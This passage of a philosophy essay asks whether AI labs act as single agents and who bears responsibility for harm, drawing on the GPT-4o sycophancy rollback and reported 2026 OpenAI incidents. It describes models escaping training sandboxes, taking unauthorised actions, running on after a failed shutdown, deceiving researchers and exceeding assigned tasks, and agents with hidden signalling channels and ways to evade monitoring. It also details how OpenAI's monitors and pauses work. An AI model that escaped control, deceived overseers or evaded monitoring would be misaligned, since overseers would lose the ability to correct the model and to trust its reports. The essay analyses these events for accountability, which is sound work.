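To model OpenAI as one agent, we need a goal that predicts what happened. "Give users what they like" predicts both the launch, because the trial users liked the model, and the withdrawal, because the wider public did not. "Follow the Model Spec" predicts only the withdrawal, so the first goal fits slightly better. But a many-agent model also fits if the managers first wanted a popular product and then wanted the embarrassment to stop.

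On 2 May, OpenAI announced a procedural change that could help separate these explanations. It would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy and planning an early trial for volunteers. If users love the next model but testers distrust it, the new rule would require OpenAI to hold it back, whereas a lab that only wanted to please its users would release it.

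OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had appeared three days earlier and contained no such rule. In it, OpenAI promised to train the model away from sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but these changes would have given the testers no more say over a launch than before.

### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved release

In 2026, OpenAI's systems got past the controls on their training and test environments several times, and some of them took unauthorised actions on outside computers. OpenAI responded by stopping parts of its work. At the same time, it was preparing to release a model called Astra, which it suspected had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities.

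OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the order of events over the summer. A statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) gives the dates of the second pause and the restart.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | The first serious incident | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let tasks resume case by case |
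| 7 August | Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| Announced on 18 August | Its safeguards needed strengthening | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 20 September | A model had found a way out of its offline training environment | Paused frontier training again |
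| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of what the company wanted | Held back the release |
| 1 October | Its own agents had exposed further flaws, and staff had strengthened the defences | Resumed frontier training |

One could describe all this as a whole correcting itself, or as managers stopping a machine.

The best evidence for self-correction is the monitoring procedure that OpenAI described in August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model has done and what it wrote while reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses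 roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

That procedure makes a pause the default. An engineer who wants to keep the run going has to justify it first, and so will anyone who later takes over her job. The tennis club deals with a flood in a similar way. The monitoring software is part of the system here and not just a tool, because the staff judge that a run has gone wrong from what the software found in material that no person could read in time.

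AI agents also contributed to the repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of them attack its training environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a hidden channel that agents could use to signal to one another. Staff used these discoveries to strengthen the defences before training resumed.

OpenAI's response also varied more than a thermostat's does, so Bennett's complaint about the thermostat doesn't apply to it. In July, the company quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided task by task what could resume and what had to change. In August, it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

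But the model in training did nothing to stop itself, and neither did the optimizer. In September the automatic stop may have failed too. Forkast, a trade publication, reports in *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the shutdown system didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If those times are right and the August procedure covered this run, the model ran after the alert for about five times the staff's 30 minutes.

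A lapse like this matters less than what the lab did next, and OpenAI did much more than restart the one run. The first pause is a bigger problem for the self-correction reading, because the August statement describes a two-week stop but no existing rule that required one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. That is a general intention, and someone still had to decide that capabilities had outrun safety. A few senior people could have made that decision by themselves, and if they did, "managers stopping a machine" is a fair description of what happened in August.

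It became less apt during the autumn, as OpenAI turned some of these decisions into procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must undergo a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the reviews work as described, the next pause will depend less on who is in charge.

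The shelved release is more closely connected to the GPT-4o affair than it looks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The company gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

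Those are problems with behaviour, and they blocked a launch, as they should under the rule of May 2025. This is some evidence that the company had adopted the rule as a goal and hadn't just made a promise in a bad week. The case isn't decisive, though, because internal testing found the problem in 2026, whereas in 2025 the tests had missed it and only the testers' impressions pointed to it. Also, by September 2026 a model that exceeded its instructions was a legal and political danger to OpenAI, so managers would have had good reason to hold this one back even if they had never heard of the rule.

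OpenAI resumed frontier training after 11 days and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. Outsiders can't yet say how complete the repairs were. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had checked the fixes.

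The company's single goal could be to release models as soon as they meet its own safety standard or as soon as outside criticism allows, and the whole sequence fits both about equally well. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites the pause as a decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. Such a disadvantage would suggest that something was at stake, but it doesn't distinguish between the two goals, because losing the public's trust would also have hurt the company. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a case where a model failed its tests while nobody outside the company was paying attention.

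### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to have in place as its models become more capable. It once included a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back that commitment when it updated the policy in February 2026. The reasoning Axios quotes starts with a single developer pausing to put safety measures in place. The usual worry is that less careful rivals would carry on and take the lead.

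An agent's goals have to fit together over time as well as at any one moment, so dropping a commitment might count against the company's unity. But it might also be a rational response to new information. Suppose a climber resolves to turn back at two o'clock wherever she is. If she is a hundred metres below the summit at two and decides the rule was too strict, she is making the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. But if she hears at noon that an avalanche has blocked the path behind her and that the safest way down is over the top, it would be foolish to turn back at two just because she had resolved to.

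On the harsher reading, Anthropic was never strongly committed to pausing, because it gave up the commitment when pausing became difficult. Such a commitment matters only when a company has a powerful model, eager customers and rivals close behind. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition can't have surprised it. The old policy may have been a bargain between people who wanted a firm limit and people who wanted to keep up with competitors, and the second group later got its way. The policy would then reflect coordination between factions rather than a goal of the company's own.

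On the kinder reading, the pause was only ever a means to making AI development safe. If a company comes to believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, keeping its promise to pause would defeat the promise's purpose. Even if the company always knew it had rivals, it could have learned that they have not made similar promises, or that no government has obliged them to. A company that changes its means but keeps its end shows the kind of unity that List and Pettit ask for. Changing a published policy is also more coherent than leaving in it a promise the company no longer intends to keep.

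It matters how close Anthropic's models were in February to the point where the old policy would have required a pause, and how close the staff believed they were. A revision made long before a rule applies is easier to attribute to reflection than one made the week before.

Anthropic's later conduct offers a weak version of the adaptation test. If Anthropic objected to pausing while others continued, it should be more willing to slow down when others do, and it should want rules that bind everyone. Axios reports that in mid-August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back part of its training, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. This doesn't settle much, because Anthropic considered its safeguards adequate, and a lab with adequate safeguards has no need to pause under either version of the policy.

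By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. According to InfoCom, the company had also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incidents. These actions roughly fit a company that still wanted to be careful and objected only to a rigid promise to stop by itself. But a purely commercial company might also favour laws that slow its competitors, and Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public.

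Even on the harsher reading, Anthropic could still be an agent. People often break resolutions and remain agents, if somewhat disunited ones. The faction story is a more serious threat to Anthropic's agency, but the public evidence doesn't show who argued for the change or how the company decided on it. It also doesn't show the training pipeline playing any part. Any unity the decision reveals belongs to the people at Anthropic and the procedures they follow, not to a larger system that includes the optimizer.

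### Accounts written by the companies themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which wrote most of it afterward for a public whose opinion mattered to them. They therefore had reason to present their decisions as the work of a single sensible mind.

The GPT-4o affair shows how much a first account can omit. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and did not mention that some testers had been uneasy. It disclosed this on 2 May. Seven months later, the *New York Times* published employees' recollections, which Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reprints. Four employees said that trial users were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. The testers who had said it felt off were the whole Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

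The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, adds that the team found HH too sycophantic and that management approved the release anyway to put engagement first. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing. Which account is correct matters for the tests. If no one named the problem, the company lacked a way to detect it, and the sycophancy tests it added later were the right fix. If a team named the problem and managers overruled it, the company already had the information, and the managers' goal prevailed over the Model Spec's.

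OpenAI wrote, "In the end, we decided to launch the model." The "we" includes both the people who had doubts and those who dismissed those doubts.

There were also signs of division behind the 2026 decisions. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the July incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. The dispute doesn't establish what any of them thought about the pauses. But the dismissed employees warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, and if so, future disagreements will leave less evidence. In November, California sued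 OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, though a trial might make internal messages public.

OpenAI has since let staff from four outside organisations, including METR, assess its work from the inside. They can examine things such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, which would help them trace how information moves through the pipeline. They are less able to find out how the company makes decisions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI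 replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

A united statement isn't necessarily misleading, since even a court that splits five to four issues one judgment. But labs, unlike courts, generally don't publish dissents, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company reached a common position through argument or its most powerful person announced it.

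The table gives a verdict on each decision. I separated the GPT-4o launch from the withdrawal, and the pauses from the shelved release, because the evidence differs. The test of what belongs to the system has no column because I used it at the start to define the candidate system. "Supports coordination" includes cases where a few managers may have imposed their decision. OpenAI's pauses score well partly because the account of them comes from OpenAI, so those marks should count for less than the same marks based on an independent investigator's account. The last column has the same entry in every row because a fair comparison would require knowing what the individual managers, testers and researchers wanted, and neither company has published that.

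| Decision | Did the information reach people who could act on it? | Did a goal of the whole guide the decision? | Did conflicts come to light and get repaired? | Does a one-agent model predict better than a many-agent model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update | Supports coordination | Record is silent | Supports coordination | Record is silent |
| OpenAI withdraws it and changes its launch rules | Supports one agent | Record is silent | Supports one agent | Record is silent |
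| OpenAI pauses training in August and September 2026 | Supports one agent | Supports one agent | Supports one agent | Record is silent |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Supports one agent | Supports one agent | Supports one agent | Record is silent |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Record is silent | Record is silent | Supports one agent | Record is silent |

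## What the verdict changes about responsibility

Something can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that it acts on, without being a sensible target for praise or blame. Pettit's table-tidying robot is an agent, but nobody would blame it for breaking a glass. Even if OpenAI acted as a single agent when it paused training in 2026, that alone wouldn't mean the company deserved credit for the pause.

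### What a responsible agent needs

List and Pettit set three further requirements. An agent is "fit to be held responsible" for a choice, in Pettit's phrase, if:

1. The choice matters morally, because the agent could do good or harm by it.
2. The agent can judge the options, which takes both a grasp of right and wrong and access to the relevant facts.
3. The agent has the control it needs to choose between the options.

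List adds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an agent must respond to its moral judgements as well as make them. It needn't know every relevant fact, as long as it has reasonable access to the facts. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List holds that control requires the agent's own beliefs and goals to make the difference to what it does. A muscle spasm doesn't meet this condition, and neither would a release caused by an engineer mistakenly copying an unfinished model to a public server.

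A research team together with its optimizer makes some choices that matter morally, such as what the reward model should favour. The people can judge those choices, but the optimizer adds nothing to their judgement, because it can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones unless someone has built the difference into the score. The team may also lack important facts, such as who will use the model, and it usually doesn't decide on the release. If the team and its optimizer form one agent, that agent can be responsible for its choice of reward, but hardly for everything the company later does with the model.

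The whole company is a better candidate for responsibility. It decides on releases and can hold one back, and its departments usually have most of the relevant facts between them. List counts compliance departments and ethics committees as ways for a company to judge what it may do. Outsiders can raise a moral objection with such a company and get reasons in reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". But an ethics committee has to be able to change what the company does. If staff ignore its advice whenever a launch is late, the company makes moral judgements without acting on them.

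### A harmful release that nobody foresaw

Suppose a lab releases a model in June, and a chain of pharmacies uses it to answer customers' questions. By September, sixty customers have gone to hospital after taking two medicines that are dangerous together. The model had told them how to take each medicine but left out the warning about combining them.

Investigators work out what happened. In February the training team added a penalty for long answers, and the optimizer produced a model that dropped the warnings at the end of its answers. In March an AI research agent assigned to make the tests cheaper removed the questions about combinations of medicines because every earlier model had answered them correctly. A manager approved the cost saving based on a one-line summary. In April the sales staff signed the contract with the pharmacies. The release board's five members saw good test results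 and voted unanimously to release the model.

Each decision looks reasonable, or only slightly careless, given what the person making it knew. But the company had all the facts. The training team, the evaluation team and the sales staff could have discovered the danger in an hour's meeting, but nobody had the job of calling one. The company therefore seems to meet the information requirement better than any of its employees.

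Philosophers call the shortfall in such cases a responsibility gap. List adopts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs if:

- a "merely minimal agent", which can act but which we don't treat as a bearer of responsibility, does something;
- nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
- a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Himmelreich's definition requires the act of a minimal agent. If the lab is only a loosely coordinated group, the release can't leave a gap of this kind unless we treat the model or the research agent as the one that acted. *Responsibility gaps* defines the term more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign to people and how much strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear. A lab that is not an agent could easily leave a gap in this broader sense.

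A gap doesn't prove that the group is responsible. List imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unusual and unforeseeable flow of pedestrians. People get hurt, but the pedestrians, police and local government have done nothing wrong, so there is no blame to assign. The June release would resemble the stampede if nothing the company knew could have revealed the danger.

As described, it is closer to another of List's cases, which he takes from Pettit. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Under the law, responsibility depended on finding a guilty individual, and the company did not count as something that could be responsible.

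### Two opposite mistakes

The ferry case shows what can go wrong if we blame only individuals for a fault in how the whole was organised. In the pharmacy case, the lab might dismiss the manager who approved the cheaper tests. She was a little careless, but her successor would join a company where still nobody compares changes to the score with changes to the tests. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, cites a larger example, Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many officials and doctors deserve some blame, but each person's share may be small, and the shares together may add up to far less blame than the harm warrants.

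The opposite mistake is to blame a whole that isn't an agent. If the lab has no beliefs or goals of its own, blaming "the lab" may protect the people who did act. Suppose the manager had received a written warning about the missing questions and did nothing about it. An apology for a failure of process would then hide her part in it. OpenAI's "we decided", about the GPT-4o launch, could protect individuals in the same way. List warns that a company could similarly delegate a risky decision to an AI system and then escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

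Even when the group is an agent, its responsibility doesn't cancel anyone else's. List holds that individuals can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out its actions, authorised them, or designed the organisation. In the pharmacy case, the sales staff carried out a decision, the release board authorised one, and somebody designed a company whose departments didn't talk to each other. But the company's blame doesn't pass automatically to everyone who works there. List cites Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that an organised group is more than its members because it includes their method of making decisions.

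The release board voted five to nil, so no member could have stopped the release by changing their vote alone. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, the members could argue that none of them is responsible. List suggests a subtler test, which asks whether someone's contribution was a necessary part of a set of causes sufficient for the result. By this test, all five members contributed, because any three votes were enough for a majority and each vote was necessary to a set of three.

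When a board votes separately on each condition for release, it can release a model that every member wanted to hold back, so the votes are less help in working out who is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Duijf and Van De Putte have worked out the necessary and sufficient conditions for a responsibility gap in this kind of procedure. A lab could use such results to check its release procedure before anything goes wrong. If it doesn't, the people who chose the procedure may still be responsible for choosing it.

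### Liability when machines did some of the work

The pharmacy case differs from the ferry disaster in that an optimizer and a research agent did some of the damage. People built both, but List thinks that AI systems above some level of autonomy are new agents, so the responsibility of their makers and operators may not cover everything the systems do. He points out that parents also make their children, and we don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults.

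List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability. Engineers could program moral rules into a system or train it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but it is extremely hard to write down all of morality, and training may come closer to human judgement. Where neither approach is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault, as in the food industry.

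Under this proposal, a regulator would have asked before June whether the model could recognise a dangerous omission and, if not, who would pay. The sixty customers could then claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects to both of his conditions. Moral machines may be technically impossible, and banning all others could lead to deaths. A medical system that can't reason morally might still make fewer mistakes than doctors, and regulators could check its performance and take it off the market. The comment also objects that strict liability is unfair. List's argument starts from cases in which no individual is fully responsible, so it seems odd to make one of them fully liable. For medical AI, the comment instead proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without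 making anyone liable for harm they aren't morally responsible for.

The fairness objection is strong against holding one engineer liable for sixty hospital stays. It is much weaker against holding the lab liable, because the lab chose to sell the model and had the facts that would have shown the danger. The comment allows that the most plausible form of strict liability is the ordinary corporate one, in which people who agreed to be responsible for a company are responsible for its products, but it says this is a rule about companies, not AI. Insurance would compensate the customers just as well, but unless the lab's premiums rose after the accident, the lab would have less reason to get its departments to talk to each other.

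A victim also has to find out whom to sue, which is difficult when many short-lived AI agents contributed to the harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp" to tie the actions of such agents to responsible humans. An A-corp would still exist after all its original agents were gone. If its owners left it with too little money, or used it to hide fraud, courts could make them pay personally. In the pharmacy case, an A-corp would help if the research agent had finished its work in March and left only a few files behind.

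### Blame when machines did some of the work

Compensation doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. Storrs-Fox considers groups with both human and AI members. We don't find a dog culpable for dirtying a carpet, because it can't understand moral matters, and many philosophers think current AI systems can't either. A company can understand them through its human members, and it keeps this ability when AI agents take over some of the work, as long as some people remain. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that action, and that this requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

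On Storrs-Fox's view, the company can be to blame for the release, because five people approved it and could have asked what the tests covered. It is less clear whether the company is to blame for removing the test questions, because a machine chose them and a manager read only one line about the removal in a summary. If no person had approved the change, the company might not be culpable for making it, though it could still be culpable for leaving the decision to a machine. Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles people have to fill, so it is unclear whether the manager's part was enough.

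On a broader individualist view, a group can have a moral property, such as blameworthiness, only through members who are capable of having it. In a mixed group, such members must occupy enough of the relevant roles and stay connected to what the group does. A company run entirely by AI systems that lacked this capacity could then never be to blame, however carefully its procedures took account of right and wrong. List grants that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. He thinks this doesn't matter as long as the company responds, and he sees no reason in principle why a different mechanism couldn't produce the same response. The disagreement makes little difference to the June release, which five people approved, but it would matter much more if research agents sat on the release board.

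In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that neither robots nor hybrids of people and robots can be morally responsible. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, on which an agent's history matters as well as its present abilities. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack autonomy because of how it acquired them. They also deny that human collectives can be morally responsible, which they call the standard view in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. On their view, only individuals could be morally responsible for the June release. Since each was at most slightly careless, much of the harm may be nobody's moral fault.

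Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts part of this argument. He compares designing a machine to covert manipulation, because the designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices. This comparison threatens to excuse companies as well, since founders design companies for a purpose. Courtenage replies that a company's choices depend on its human members, whose freedom it can draw on. He can therefore blame the lab for the release. He would find it harder to blame the lab for something that followed from a program's output without anyone considering it, because no human made a choice at that point.

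Parents and teachers shape people's beliefs and desires, and we still hold adults responsible. Anyone who excuses machines because of their design therefore has to explain why engineering is different. Courtenage concedes that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its designers specified its aims only loosely. Even then, the optimizer wouldn't be responsible, because it makes no moral judgements.

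### Which answers depend on the lab being one agent

Compensation doesn't depend on whether the lab and its training pipeline form one agent. The law already treats a company as a person for many purposes, and strict liability, insurance and A-corps could all work even if the lab were only a loosely coordinated group. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that courts could use the objective standard of negligence law. Under that standard, an owner could be liable if an AI agent acted unreasonably while serving the owner's purposes, even though the AI agent had no moral understanding.

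Individuals are responsible for their own roles whether or not the lab is an agent. But if it isn't, no one else can bear any responsibility that the individuals' shares don't cover. That is a reason to look harder at the directors, who could have assigned someone to compare the tests with the changes in training, but it doesn't justify exaggerating what the manager did.

List, Storrs-Fox and Courtenage all hold that a group can be to blame only if it is an agent, so on their views whether the lab itself can be to blame does depend on the verdict. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that the lab can't be to blame in either case. Someone who does blame the lab may also have to reconsider the usual belief that groups have no moral rights, since Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best case for blaming groups casts doubt on it.

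Whom we can blame also depends on which candidate system is the agent. If the staff form an agent without the machines, we can blame that agent in the familiar way and treat the research agent as equipment it used badly. But the human members of a mixed group may not form an agent by themselves. Storrs-Fox compares them to the left-handed employees of a company, who have no goals or actions as a group and wouldn't acquire any if AI agents replaced all their right-handed colleagues. If the human members don't form an agent, only the mixed group could be to blame, and only for actions in which people played the right part.

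A finding of loose coordination wouldn't necessarily help a lab with its regulator. List argues that powerful organisations should get a licence for high-stakes work only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company wasn't fit, he says, nobody should have let it run ferries. A regulator who accepted this argument would stop a loosely coordinated lab from selling models to pharmacies until it had procedures for combining what its departments know and acting on it.
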